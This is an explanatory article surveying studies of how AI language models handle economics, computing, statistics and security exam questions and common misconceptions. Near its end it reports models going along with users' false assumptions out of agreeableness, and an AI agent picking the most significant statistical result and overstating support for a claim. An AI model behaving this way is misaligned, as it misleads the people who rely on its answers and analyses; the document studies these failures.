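In one question, a monopolist sells apples and a competitive industry sells pears. Both fruits sell at the same price, and you would be equally happy with either. Which should you buy if you care about social gain? The correct answer is the apple, but GPT-4 chose the pear because competitive markets are efficient, while monopolies restrict output and cause losses to society.

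The social gain from one more piece of fruit is its value to the buyer, V, minus the marginal cost, MC, of producing it. Competition pushes the price P down to marginal cost, so a pear costs P to produce. A monopolist charges more than marginal cost, so an apple costs less than P to produce. Therefore

V − MC(apple) > V − P = V − MC(pear).

If both fruits sell for $1 and the apple costs 80 cents to produce, buying the apple saves society 20 cents. Monopolies are inefficient because they sell too little, so buying one more apple slightly reduces that inefficiency.

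GPT-4's general statements about monopoly and competition were standard economics, but they compared two kinds of market, and the question was about a single purchase.

Later models made the same mistake. In March 2024, the economist Alex Tabarrok gave Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus a version of the question with the fruits swapped, and reported the result in *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg’s Economics Exam* (Marginal Revolution, 2024). Claude also recommended the competitive fruit. It correctly stated that the monopolist's price is above marginal cost, but did not conclude that the monopolist's fruit is cheaper to produce. It reached the right answer after several rounds of leading questions, but Tabarrok noted that these are of little use to someone who doesn't already know the answer.

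Landsburg (2024), in *What Aspiring Economists Aren't Being Taught*, reported that the latest ChatGPT still got the question wrong. Most of his second-year students could solve it, but almost none of the lawyers, accountants, entrepreneurs and scientists he tried it on could. The question is the best candidate for a shared misconception in either script, because models from two companies and many educated people made the same mistake. However, Landsburg gave no figures for the people he asked, and with only two fruits to choose from, some agreement is inevitable.

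One reader got GPT-4 to choose the apple twice in a row. The reader had told it to answer as Landsburg, to avoid generalising about types of market, and to calculate the gain from this particular purchase step by step. The reader later found that the last two instructions, not the role, led to this answer. GPT-4 could therefore do the calculation when told to, but gave the textbook generalisation by default.

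### Is inelastic demand a sign of collusion?

Another question was whether inelastic demand for gasoline makes it more likely that oil companies are colluding. Demand is inelastic when sales fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises. GPT-4 answered "true", because companies in this position can raise prices without losing many sales. Landsburg marked this "exactly wrong", because colluding companies would already have raised the price.

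To see why, suppose that a monopolist sells Q units at price P. Revenue is P × Q. Let ε be the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by 1%. The change in revenue from selling one more unit, called marginal revenue, is

MR = P + Q·(dP/dQ) = P(1 − 1/ε).

If demand is inelastic, ε is less than 1 and marginal revenue is negative. Selling fewer units would then bring in more revenue, and producing fewer would also cost less. For example, if a 10% price rise reduces sales by 4%, revenue rises by 5.6% (1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056). A monopolist would therefore keep raising the price at least until demand is no longer inelastic. Companies that collude successfully act like a monopolist, so inelastic demand at the current price is evidence that they are not colluding.

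The first reader to comment objected that inelastic demand makes collusion more tempting. Landsburg agreed, but replied that if demand has been inelastic for some time, collusion is probably not feasible. The reader then suggested that companies might collude but keep prices low enough to avoid attention from competition authorities. Landsburg said he would have been delighted to see this in a student's answer. His own answer therefore assumes that colluding companies can charge whatever they like.

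Other readers gave the question to Google's Bard, and to GPT-4 again with a different prompt. Both now answered "false", on the grounds that inelastic demand doesn't prove collusion. Neither answer included the point that inelastic demand is evidence against collusion, so Landsburg said they deserved no marks either. Under the rule Aaronson used for true/false items, both would have counted as correct.

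In the 2024 article, Landsburg described a similar question. A frost kills half of Florida's orange crop, the price more than doubles, and growers make more money. Does this show that the growers have monopoly power? It doesn't, because a monopolist would have planted fewer oranges without waiting for a frost. Landsburg asked top economics students at a college that no longer taught price theory, and they all explained the relevant theory but got the answer wrong. ChatGPT had failed physics questions in much the same way in 2023.

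### Some of the mistakes contradicted each other

GPT-4 made opposite errors about pricing, unlike a student with a stable misconception. In a question about grocery stores that merge into a monopoly, it set the price equal to marginal cost, as a competitive industry would. In a question about a diner that can charge for entry, it used the ordinary monopoly rule instead. Landsburg pointed out that the diner's owner should sell hamburgers at marginal cost and make money from the entry fee.

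GPT-4 also changed its answer to a question about Giffen goods, which people buy more of when the price rises. The question was whether cashews can be a Giffen good for Alice, who eats fewer of them when peanuts become more expensive. GPT-4's first answer suggested that they are not. This matched Landsburg's conclusion, but he gave the answer zero because it had no supporting argument.

The argument is that more expensive peanuts make cashews relatively cheap, which should lead Alice to eat more cashews. She eats fewer, so the reason must be that the higher price of peanuts has left her poorer. People buy more of a Giffen good when they become poorer, so cashews cannot be one. This reasoning depends on the assumption that Alice does not simply eat the two kinds of nut together, which is not stated in the question. When readers ran the question again, GPT-4 usually replied that there was not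 enough information, and Landsburg gave those answers zero as well.

### Mistakes in the answer key

The grocery question also exposed errors in Landsburg's own solution. In the question, 20 families rent homes in a town at $20 a month. The stores pay $2 a pound for groceries, and each family buys 13 − P pounds at price P. If the stores merge into a monopoly, how many families will leave?

Landsburg first gave the monopoly price as $4. The correct price is $7.50, because the monopolist's marginal revenue, 13 − 2Q, equals the cost of $2 when Q = 5.5. Readers pointed out the error and Landsburg corrected it. He said he never takes marks off students for this kind of slip.

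The rest of the solution still depended on the old price. In it, higher grocery prices cost each family $20 in consumer surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay. Each family would be willing to pay $20 less to live in the town, and 4 of the 20 would leave. The supply of homes is Q = P, and the original demand is Q = 100 − 4P. In the comments on *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, a reader called L showed that a $20 drop in what families are willing to pay changes demand to Q = 100 − 4(P + 20). Only 4 families would remain, so 16 would leave. Landsburg agreed with the equation, but the answer in the post is still that 4 leave.

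At the corrected price of $7.50, the loss per family is ½(11²) − ½(5.5²), or about $45. No family was willing to pay more than $25 to live in the town, so by Landsburg's method everyone would leave. He had also left out a condition his students were given, that the monopolist ignores how its prices affect the town's population. Without that condition, the stores would charge less to keep their customers.

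Even so, GPT-4 was wrong to say that the question could not be answered. When a reader tried the question again, GPT-4 found the correct price and showed that $4 was wrong, but it still asked for more information about the families.

Landsburg missed an arithmetic error too. Another question asked how much an amusement park's owner should pay for a fence that would make it possible to charge for entry. GPT-4 answered $216.61. Landsburg gave it 2 points for seeing that the owner could capture the customers' surplus, and wrote that its calculation of profit without the fence was fine. GPT-4 had put that profit at $43.44, but it should have been $45.45. Its value for the fence had a much larger error. The park would sell about 4.55 rides, and nobody would pay more than $20 for one, so the rides could not be worth more than $91 to customers. The fence is worth about $2 if all customers are alike,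 which is another condition Landsburg had left out.

Readers argued most about a question on free coffee. Each day, 100 people queue for raspberries sold at a controlled price. The government gives them coffee that costs $1 a cup, but they value it at 75 cents. GPT-4 calculated the social cost as $100 − $75 = $25. Landsburg's answer was $100, because more people will join the queue, or the same people will arrive earlier, until the extra waiting cancels out the benefit of the coffee.

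One reader replied that a longer queue needs more coffee, so the cost would exceed $100. Landsburg agreed at first, then decided that $100 was better because the supply of raspberries limits how many people can buy them. He also accepted that $25 would be right if nobody expected the coffee, or if a lottery decided who could queue. GPT-4 mentioned neither assumption and got zero.

A reader called Nick described the questions as brainteasers that many economists with PhDs would get wrong. Landsburg disagreed, at least about the coffee question, but he said his students had an advantage over GPT-4 because they had done a lot of homework that taught them how to interpret such questions.

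### An A in economics from another professor

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT a D on a labour economics midterm, then publicly bet that AI would not reliably get A's on his exams by January 2029. Under the terms in *AI Bet*, he would mark the AI's answers to his six most recent midterms himself, and the AI would get one attempt at each. Three months later, GPT-4 took the same labour economics midterm. Caplan reports in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. Barnett, the other party to the bet, marked a separate attempt and gave it 66 in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*.

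Caplan had already put the first exam online, so he also tested GPT-4 on one from a new course. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he gave it 74 out of 90, the highest score in the class.

| Exam | GPT-4's score | Students | How the professor gave marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, quantum computing | 69/100 | Average 74.4 | Verdict only on true/false items, working elsewhere |
| Landsburg, economics | 4/90 | Median about 75% | Almost nothing without the key idea |
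| Caplan, labour economics | 73/100 | Three scored higher | Partial credit, mostly for the explanation |
| Caplan, public policy | 74/90 | None scored higher | Partial credit for the explanation |

The type of question explains part of the difference. On the labour economics exam, GPT-4 got full marks for two questions about what well-known economists, including Landsburg, had argued. It did worst when it had to work out a consequence. For example, the exam asked whether mechanics' wages will definitely rise if the government starts licensing mechanics but the quality of their work stays the same. Licensing reduces the number of mechanics, and demand for their work does not fall, so wages must rise. GPT-4 answered that they might not, because customers may refuse to pay more for the same quality, and it got 3 out of 10.

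GPT-4 got 4 out of 10 on a question about student loans. If loans are hard to get across the whole economy, fewer people study, and the financial return for those who do is higher. A selfish student who learns this has more reason to stay in education. GPT-4 said the student would have less reason, because they might not get a loan. As with the apples and pears, it gave a familiar association that did not answer the question.

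A commenter on Caplan's newsletter, Bet On It, checked how much the two questions about economists' views had raised GPT-4's score. Replacing those marks with GPT-4's average on the other true/false questions reduced the total to 63.5, still an A. On those four other questions alone, GPT-4 got 21 marks out of 40, or 53%, which would be a B on Caplan's scale and is far better than the 4% Landsburg gave it.

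Differences in marking also affect a model's grade. Caplan gave 3 or 4 marks for answers with the wrong verdict if part of the reasoning was sound, and any score of 60 or more was an A. Landsburg would probably have given zero for the same answers. One of Aaronson's readers suggested that partial credit helps a model more than a student, because students who are stuck often leave a question blank.

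The public policy exam had one calculation, about the population at which a pandemic measure would do more harm than good, and GPT-4 got it exactly right. Several other questions were about opinions Caplan had published. Commenters on Bet On It compared the exam to a reading comprehension test, and one objected that GPT-4 had lost marks for not sharing Caplan's politics. A high score on such an exam is weak evidence of whether GPT-4 would avoid a tempting mistake in a new situation.

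### Definitions and proofs in a computing course

A larger study, *Can ChatGPT Pass a Theory of Computing Course?* (Golesteanu, Vowinkel and Dougherty, 2024), found a similar gap between recalling a definition and working through an argument. The researchers tested ChatGPT, running GPT-4, on a United States Military Academy course that covers which problems a computer can solve in principle. ChatGPT averaged 82% on the three exams, a B−, and 90% after hints and a second try.

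They also wrote 450 questions, split equally among true/false, multiple choice and proofs. They marked the reasoning as well as the final answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. If a response scored below 4, they told ChatGPT the score and asked it to improve, allowing up to three attempts. Counting its best attempt at each question, ChatGPT scored 91.5% on true/false questions, 87.3% on multiple choice and 78.8% on proofs. All three figures would presumably have been lower without the retries.

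ChatGPT was good at stating definitions and giving examples, but it had trouble with proofs that must cover every possible case. To prove that a language is not "regular", for instance, students often show that every way of dividing a certain string into parts leads to a contradiction, but ChatGPT left out some divisions. It also had trouble with small changes in wording, because they can reverse the correct answer.

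On one question, ChatGPT and nearly all the students wrongly concluded that Rice's theorem applied. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of the set of inputs a program accepts. The property in the question depended partly on whether a program accepts a copy of its own code. Two programs can accept the same inputs but have different code, so one may have this property while the other does not, and the theorem doesn't apply. ChatGPT and these students treated the program's code like any other input.

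Another error was on an exam question about whether an algorithm can check that a program stops on every input within a fixed number of steps. ChatGPT's answer was that this is impossible because there are infinitely many inputs. But a program that runs for only 100 steps can read at most 100 symbols of its input, so it is enough to test inputs up to that length. The error may have come from a more familiar result, that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This explanation is a guess, because Golesteanu and colleagues did not connect the two.

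### How later models have done

Aaronson considered giving GPT-4 his December 2023 exam, but he does not appear to have published a result for it or for any newer model. Willison (2025) quotes a later post in which Aaronson described using GPT-5 Thinking on a research problem in quantum complexity theory, well beyond the level of his undergraduate exam. Its first answer was confident and plausible but wrong. Aaronson had to recognise the mistake himself, but after he explained it, the model's answers improved over several rounds and helped him solve the problem.

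Newer models have done well on exams in some other subjects. In 2025, Blair-Stanek and Tobin gave OpenAI's o3 their law exams and marked it on the same curve as their students (*Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?*, 2026). Its grades ranged from A+ to B. In *Testing LLMs on Undergraduate Music Theory*, five recent models passed a test whose writer meant it to be very hard. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, got every question right, while older models did much worse.

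Results in more specialised subjects were still uneven in early 2026. In *Social Choice Quiz Results*, Peters (2026) gave models 25 questions on the mathematics of voting, all in one prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 20 right, GPT-5.2 Thinking got 12, and o3 got 8.

The latest published result for Landsburg's exam seems to be his 2024 report on the fruit question. A high score from a current model would be hard to interpret, because the questions and his answers have been online since 2023. A model that had learned the published answer key might repeat the key's error about how many families leave the town.

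## Can a model reject a misconception and still get the concept wrong?

On Aaronson's exam, GPT-4 correctly answered a question about the CHSH game but justified its answer with an unrelated theorem. One answer can't show how often this happens. Researchers have collected larger samples in statistics by testing language models on statisticians' published lists of the ways people misread statistical methods.

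### What a p-value and a confidence interval mean

Researchers use a p-value to compare their data with a hypothesis, usually the "null hypothesis" that there is no effect. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions behind the calculation are true. Suppose you toss a coin ten times and get nine heads. A fair coin would land on the same side at least nine times with probability 22/1,024, so p = 0.021.

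People often misread 0.021 as the probability that the coin is fair. That probability also depends on how common unfair coins are. If one coin in a thousand is weighted to land heads 90% of the time and the rest are fair, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten tosses is still about 96% likely to be fair. Other people take 1 − p as the probability that an effect is real, or that a repeat of the study would find it again.

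Many researchers call a result "statistically significant" if p is below 0.05. Critics use the word "dichotomania" for the habit of treating results below this threshold as showing an effect and results above it as showing none.

A 95% confidence interval is a range that researchers calculate from their data. If they repeated the study many times and all their assumptions held, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The usual misreading is that a particular interval, say 2 to 8, has a 95% chance of containing the true value. The 95% describes how the method performs over many studies and doesn't apply to a single interval once it has been calculated.

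Academics make these mistakes too. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (McShane, Gal and Duhachek, 2025) describes a 2002 study in which Haller and Krauss showed psychologists and students a test result with p = 0.01 and six statements about it. All six were false, and the instructions warned that this was possible. None of the 44 students marked all six as false, and only 10 of the 69 lecturers and professors did (6 of the 30 who taught statistics and 4 of the 39 who did not).

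### Twenty-six false statements

Weise, Stenzhorn and Wagenpfeil (2025), in *Better ask ChatGPT?!*, tested whether models accept misreadings like these. They gave 26 false statements from a widely cited guide to GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. One prompt only asked whether the statement was true or false. The other placed the statement in the context of null hypothesis testing.

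| Model | Rejected, with context | Explanation fully correct | Rejected, no context | Explanation fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 of 26 | 21 | 17 of 26 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 of 26 | 23 | 17 of 26 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 25 of 26 | 22 | 23 of 26 | 18 |

With context, the models rejected 97% of the statements on average, but only 85% of their explanations were fully correct. Without it, the figures were 73% and 54%.

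Every statement in the test was false, so a program that always answers "false" would score 100%. The smallest Llama also scored 100% when given context. Its verdicts alone are not enough to tell whether it understood the statements or whether the longer prompt made it more likely to answer "false". A better test would include true statements that differ from the false ones by only a few words.

Explanations are harder than verdicts to get right by accident. With context, the three models rejected misconceptions 76 times in total but gave only 66 fully correct explanations, so at least 10 rejections came with a flawed explanation. Without context, at least 15 of the 57 rejections came with one. Context therefore seems to have improved the explanations as well as the verdicts.

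Weise and colleagues concluded that performance depended more on the prompt than on the model. This is clearer for the two Llama models than for GPT-4, which rejected only two more statements with the context. Without context, the models rejected 82% of the statements about single p-values and 60% of those about confidence intervals.

### Replacing one fallacy with another

*Classifying 25 Misinterpretations of Statistical Tests*, a 2026 preprint, examined the explanations more closely. The researchers gave six model configurations 25 false statements, either all in one message or one at a time. They asked for only a label in some prompts and for a judgment with corrections in others.

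*Classifying 25 Misinterpretations of Statistical Tests* reports that responses which correctly rejected a statement often introduced another fallacy. The models also wrongly accepted some statements when they received all 25 together, and a few statements accounted for many of these errors. They made far fewer of them when they received the statements one at a time, and some configurations made none.

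Suppose a user asks whether p = 0.03 means that a drug has a 3% chance of being useless. The model answers that this is false, because 0.03 is below 0.05 and the drug therefore works. The model is right to reject the claim, but its explanation is a case of dichotomania, because it treats the 0.05 threshold as the line between drugs that work and drugs that don't.

The researchers looked for fallacies from a glossary they had prepared in advance. Some entries are plain errors, such as overconfident readings of intervals. Others, such as "oversimplification", are matters of degree, so the number of explanations counted as flawed depends on how strict the reader is.

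In *Are ChatGPT and Copilot Reliable for Health Education on Statistical Testing?* (2024), Rovetta and Mansournia asked ChatGPT 3.5 and Microsoft's Copilot to explain p-values and confidence intervals, then judged the answers very strictly, passage by passage. They partly accepted ChatGPT's definition of a p-value, which was close to the one above, but objected that it left out the other assumptions, such as a representative sample and working instruments. They marked the next passage, that a low p-value indicates "evidence for a significant effect or difference", as completely incorrect. They agreed with the passage after it, that a p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect, but pointed out that it contradicted the previous one.

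ChatGPT's answer on confidence intervals had a similar problem. It first described the confidence level as the probability that the interval will contain the true value, which is the usual misreading. In the next sentence, it correctly explained that about 95% of the intervals from many samples would contain the value.

Other statisticians might have been more lenient than Rovetta and Mansournia, who rejected, for example, ChatGPT's statement that confidence intervals help researchers assess the precision of an estimate. Many textbooks say the same, but they objected that the calculation ignores errors such as a badly calibrated instrument. They did not count ChatGPT's mistakes over repeated attempts, so their comments show how a single answer can mix right and wrong statements, but not how often this happened.

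### Which of two averages is larger?

Judging a statement about p-values is a different task from reading a study's results. McShane and colleagues gave models a summary, including a p-value, of an imaginary study of people with terminal cancer. One group wrote every day about their blessings and lived an average of 8.2 months after diagnosis. The other wrote about other people's misfortunes and lived an average of 7.5 months.

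The models had to choose the most accurate summary of the results from four options: the first group's average was greater, it was smaller, there was no difference, or this could not be determined. The first option is correct whatever the p-value, because 8.2 is greater than 7.5.

Two more questions were about an imaginary trial in which 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B. One was whether a new patient would be more likely to recover with drug A, and the other was which drug the model would advise doctors to prescribe.

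The researchers tested 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in August and September 2024. They ran each version of a question in 100 separate trials at each p-value. They later added o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025. The table shows how many of the 100 answers were correct when p was just below and just above 0.05.

| Model | Larger average: p = 0.049 | p = 0.051 | New patient: p = 0.049 | p = 0.051 | Prescription: p = 0.049 | p = 0.051 |
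|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 94 | 100 | 31 | 100 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 94 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the larger average every time at p = 0.049 and never at p = 0.051. Other models changed their answers at the looser threshold of 0.10, which some researchers also use. At p = 0.101, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 8 times in 100 and o3-mini was never right.

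The answer to the new-patient question is open to dispute, since nobody can be certain that drug A is better. McShane and colleagues start with no preference between the drugs, which makes the probability that drug A is better

1 − p/2.

This is 97.55% when p is 0.049 and 97.45% when p is 0.051. Readers who reject this calculation and prefer to answer that it cannot be determined should give that answer in both cases, because the evidence is almost the same. GPT-4 chose drug A 100 times on one side of the 0.05 threshold and once on the other.

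GPT-4 also advised doctors to prescribe drug A in every trial, even at p-values where it would not say the drug gave patients a better chance. This may be partly because the prescription question had no "cannot be determined" option. McShane and Gal had found a similar difference among academic researchers, who did better on the prescription question when p was above 0.05.

These errors fit the definition of a misconception better than most of those in the physics tests, because they recur in nearly every trial and researchers make them too. The models' explanations also tended to rely on the 0.05 threshold. GPT-4o described p = 0.049 as evidence of a difference between the drugs and p = 0.051 as not enough evidence. It even mentioned statistical significance in trials where the summary gave no p-value.

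Larger and newer models did not reliably do better. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest and oldest Claude model in the study, has a perfect score in the table. However, the correct answer was always option A, which would favor a model that tends to pick the first option. Haiku chose other options under some conditions, so it wasn't always picking A. A preference for A can't explain why other models changed their answers at 0.05, because the options stayed in the same order.

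In early 2025, McShane and colleagues doubted that larger models or more human feedback would solve the problem, since models learn from text in which people make the same mistakes. Testing that prediction would require asking current models the three questions.

### Good advice can make the answers worse

In 2016, the American Statistical Association published six principles to correct common misuses of p-values. The third is that conclusions should not depend only on whether a p-value passes a specific threshold. McShane and colleagues added the principles to some of their prompts and expected the models to improve.

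Some models did worse with the principles in the prompt. On the new-patient question at p = 0.051, adding all six reduced GPT-4o mini's correct answers from 99 to 10 and Claude 3 Haiku's from 100 to 0. With only the third principle, Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped choosing drug A even at p = 0.01, where it had previously chosen that drug every time.

The researchers suggest that a prompt full of references to p-values and significance leads the models to give these ideas more weight. The models may also have treated the principles as a general warning against drawing conclusions, which would better explain Gemini's answers at p = 0.01. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

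The tables in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* show exceptions, most clearly for o3-mini. In one version of the question about the two averages, with p = 0.101, o3-mini's correct answers rose from 15 to 61 with all six principles and to 72 with only the third. The principles hardly changed its answers to the prescription question.

A different change in wording helped much more. When every option about the two averages began with "Speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study", Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correct answers at p = 0.051 rose from 0 to 100. The model could compare 8.2 with 7.5 once the options made clear that the question was only about these patients. Without those words, it seems to have answered the more familiar question of whether the result was significant. The same words had made little difference to academic researchers.

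Asking a model to be accurate can also make its summaries less accurate. Healthcare in Europe reported on a study in which ten leading models wrote 4,900 summaries of scientific articles. Six of the ten systematically exaggerated the original claims, and prompts that asked for accuracy made the exaggeration worse. An overstated summary isn't necessarily a misconception, but a general request for accuracy doesn't specify which of a claim's conditions the model must keep.

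### Security folklore

People hold many misconceptions about digital security, such as that employers can't track staff who browse in private mode. Chen, Arunasalam and Celik (2023) built a test from such misconceptions in *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?* They collected about 400 papers, looked for studies of what the public believes about security and privacy, and extracted around 500 misconceptions. After they removed duplicates, 122 remained.

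In March 2023, the researchers told ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) and Google's Bard that they had heard each claim, and asked whether it was true. Two of the researchers independently sorted the responses by whether each one rejected the claim, supported it, partly supported it or took no position. They agreed closely and settled the remaining differences by discussion.

They asked about each claim once, then four more times in the same words, and then once in each of four paraphrases. A claim counted as supported if any response in the set supported it, and as rejected only if all of them rejected it.

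| Responses to each claim | Bard: supported | Bard: rejected | ChatGPT: supported | ChatGPT: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 26.2% | 72.1% | 16.4% | 70.5% |
| Five, same wording | 30.3% | 63.9% | 27.0% | 58.2% |
| Five, different wordings | 39.3% | 47.5% | 33.6% | 45.9% |

Asking again did not make the chatbots less accurate. A claim counts as supported if at least one response supports it, so extra attempts can only raise the share of supported claims. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because both use five responses. Rewording the claims raised the share supported by 9 percentage points for Bard and nearly 7 for ChatGPT.

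Bard took the same position in all five responses for 85% of the claims when the wording stayed the same, but for only 56% when it changed. Many of the wrong answers therefore depended on the phrasing rather than reflecting a stable misconception. People whose phrasing drew a wrong answer would still have received bad advice. Since the researchers treated every claim as false, a chatbot that always said no would again have scored 100%.

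ChatGPT did worst on the 14 claims about law, supporting 6 of them on its first attempt. One was that consent to the use of personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, must be "explicit". Chen and colleagues found that the chatbots confused this word with "unambiguous", which has a different legal meaning. The two words are close in ordinary English, so a wrong answer may come from missing a legal distinction rather than repeating security folklore.

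The chatbots sometimes affirmed a misconception and then correctly explained why it was false. When Chen and colleagues asked whether the GDPR gives people an absolute right to be forgotten, ChatGPT began with "Yes, it is true" and then explained that the right is not absolute. About 3% of ChatGPT's responses and about 1% of Bard's had this pattern. The researchers counted them as correct because they judged the whole response, but someone who read only the first line would have come away with the misconception.

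In a sample of the chatbots' wrong answers, about a quarter of the valid links led to pages that refuted the misconception in the answer. ChatGPT had no internet access at the time, so it can't have looked up its answers on these pages.

### Two good answers about HTTPS

Three years later, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, tested newer models on questions from real users. They found 14,727 prompts about security and privacy in a public collection of chatbot conversations and selected 270 that asked for advice. Five models answered each prompt ten times with their default settings, which included reasoning and web search for the three commercial models.

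For each question, two AI models drafted checklists of what a good answer should contain, and two researchers combined and corrected them. Three models then scored the responses from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the three scores because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave their own responses the highest marks. They also measured whether a model's ten answers to the same question were consistent with one another.

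| Model | Average score | Questions with an average of 7 or more | Questions answered consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.67 | 98% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.52 | 94% | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.47 | 91% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3 | 7.90 | 77% | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 | 6.71 | 47% | 97.4% |

Llama 4 was the most consistent model and had the lowest scores. Some of its errors were unrelated to folklore. For example, it mistook "dox", which means to publish someone's private details, for the antibiotic doxycycline. The scores aren't directly comparable with the 2023 error rates because the questions and marking were different.

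One user had asked whether HTTPS, the secure connection that browsers used to show with a padlock, makes a website safe. "Websites that use HTTPS are trustworthy" was one of the 122 misconceptions in the 2023 test. Kim, Wu and colleagues quote two responses from Claude Opus 4.7, which both rejected the misconception and scored at least 9. But one said that HTTPS guarantees encryption and a check on the site's domain name, while the other said that it meant only encryption.

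The second response is wrong. With HTTPS, a website must also present a certificate that links the connection to its domain name. Otherwise, someone who controls a public Wi-Fi network could pose as your bank's website over an encrypted connection. The response also advised the user to check that the domain name is exactly right, which is good advice but works only because of the certificate check that the response left out.

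The high scores show the limits of marking with a checklist. A response can get credit for warning about fake websites without losing any for a false statement about how HTTPS works. The practical advice was sound in both responses, so either would probably keep the user safe, but the one with the false statement would leave a student less prepared to explain HTTPS in an exam.

### Knowing the rule and applying it

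HTTPS also appears in Siddiq and colleagues' list of 51 software-security errors. They gave five models tasks that ranged from recalling facts to designing secure programs, then looked for recurring mistakes in responses that scored 60% or less. In some responses, the models presented HTTPS as a defence against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to send harmful code to its visitors. HTTPS does not stop this, because it protects whatever the website sends, including the harmful code.

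Models also made a mistake about protecting private records. Suppose a web page shows your invoice at an address that ends in 123, and anyone who changes the number to 124 can read someone else's. Models proposed fixing this kind of flaw by accepting only POST requests, which send the number in the body of a message instead of the address. An attacker can change the number there too, so the program needs to check whether the user has permission to see invoice 124.

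An entry on the list doesn't always mean that a model got the concept wrong. In the program-repair tasks, a working fix with a superficial explanation scored 3 out of 5, or 60%, which was low enough to be listed. Some entries are also debatable. For example, models were marked wrong for treating division by zero as a security vulnerability, but it can crash a program, and an attacker may be able to use that to shut down a service.

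The researchers concluded that models are good at recalling security facts but much weaker at evaluating and designing systems. This was true of Llama 3.1, which scored between 71% and 77% on multiple-choice questions but less than 50 out of 100 on case studies. But GPT-5-Mini scored 84% and 88% on two sets of multiple-choice questions, 93 out of 100 on the case studies and 43.5 out of 50 on the design projects. The marking schemes differed, so these scores are only roughly comparable, but they show no sign that this model was worse at using its knowledge than at recalling it.

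Models can also recognize a misconception but fail to correct it when a user takes it for granted. Neuroscience News' *AI Excels at Spotting Brain Myths* describes an international study in which models correctly judged about 80% of statements about the brain and learning, more than experienced teachers did. But when a practical question assumed a myth was true, the models often went along with it. For instance, if a teacher asked for exercises for "visual learners", a model might write them without mentioning that the evidence does not support teaching to learning styles.

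The researchers blamed the models' tendency to be agreeable. The models were much more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to correct false assumptions. This was more specific than a request for accuracy because it identified what to look for, but a teacher who believes in learning styles has no particular reason to add it.

When a model analyses data on its own, there may be no user statement to correct. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) gives examples from an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps without supervision. In one task, the agent tested whether modern humans lose more teeth during life than other primates. It compared humans with three groups of primates and got p-values of 0.078, 0.145 and 0.684. The smallest came from a comparison in which chimpanzees lost more teeth than humans, the opposite of the claim. The agent still rated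 its support for the claim at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100.

The researchers thought the agent was treating high p-values as signs of strong significance, the reverse of what they mean. The score of 60 could also have another explanation. Two of the three comparisons did point towards humans, and the agent admitted that some of the comparisons lacked strong statistical support.

The researchers also found that the agent tried several statistical models and relied on the one with the most significant result, which makes a false finding more likely. If there is no real effect and an analyst runs five independent tests, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. An agent can make this mistake without stating a false definition of a p-value, so a true-or-false test of definitions would not detect it.

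## Why do readers miss these errors, and what do experts do differently?

Fixed tests miss some errors, so readers have to catch the rest. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that students overlook many mistakes and that people who already know the subject catch more of them.

Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, had 24 undergraduates judge answers from GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku to ten questions on digital circuits. All were taking or had recently finished a course on the subject. No model matched the official solution on any of the first seven questions, yet the students accepted these wrong answers as correct in 68% of their judgments. The models often described a standard textbook circuit instead of the one in the diagram, which would look familiar to anyone who had studied the textbook.

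The 68% figure depends on marking by another AI system, Perplexity, which compared each answer with the official solution and gave no partial credit. The students also knew which models they were comparing, so a company's reputation may have influenced them.

In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), novice software engineering students rated 82% of 962 AI outputs "perfect" and reported a major error in only five. These ratings measure how often the students noticed errors, which may differ from how often errors occurred. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports that students catch invented references, which anyone can look up, but miss flawed reasoning in subjects they don't know well.

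*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) compared how novices and experts used an AI assistant while taking a test. The experts mainly used it to check their own answers, and they were more likely to recognise and ignore its false statements. The novices used it when they were unsure of an answer, so they had less to compare its statements with.

### Earlier studies of ChatGPT's readers

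In one experiment, the gap between students and experts depended on the question. Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, gave about 100 physics students three mechanics questions with four answers each. The researchers told the students that ChatGPT had written all the answers, but they had written one correct answer to each question themselves. The other three were all wrong, incomplete, imprecise or misleading.

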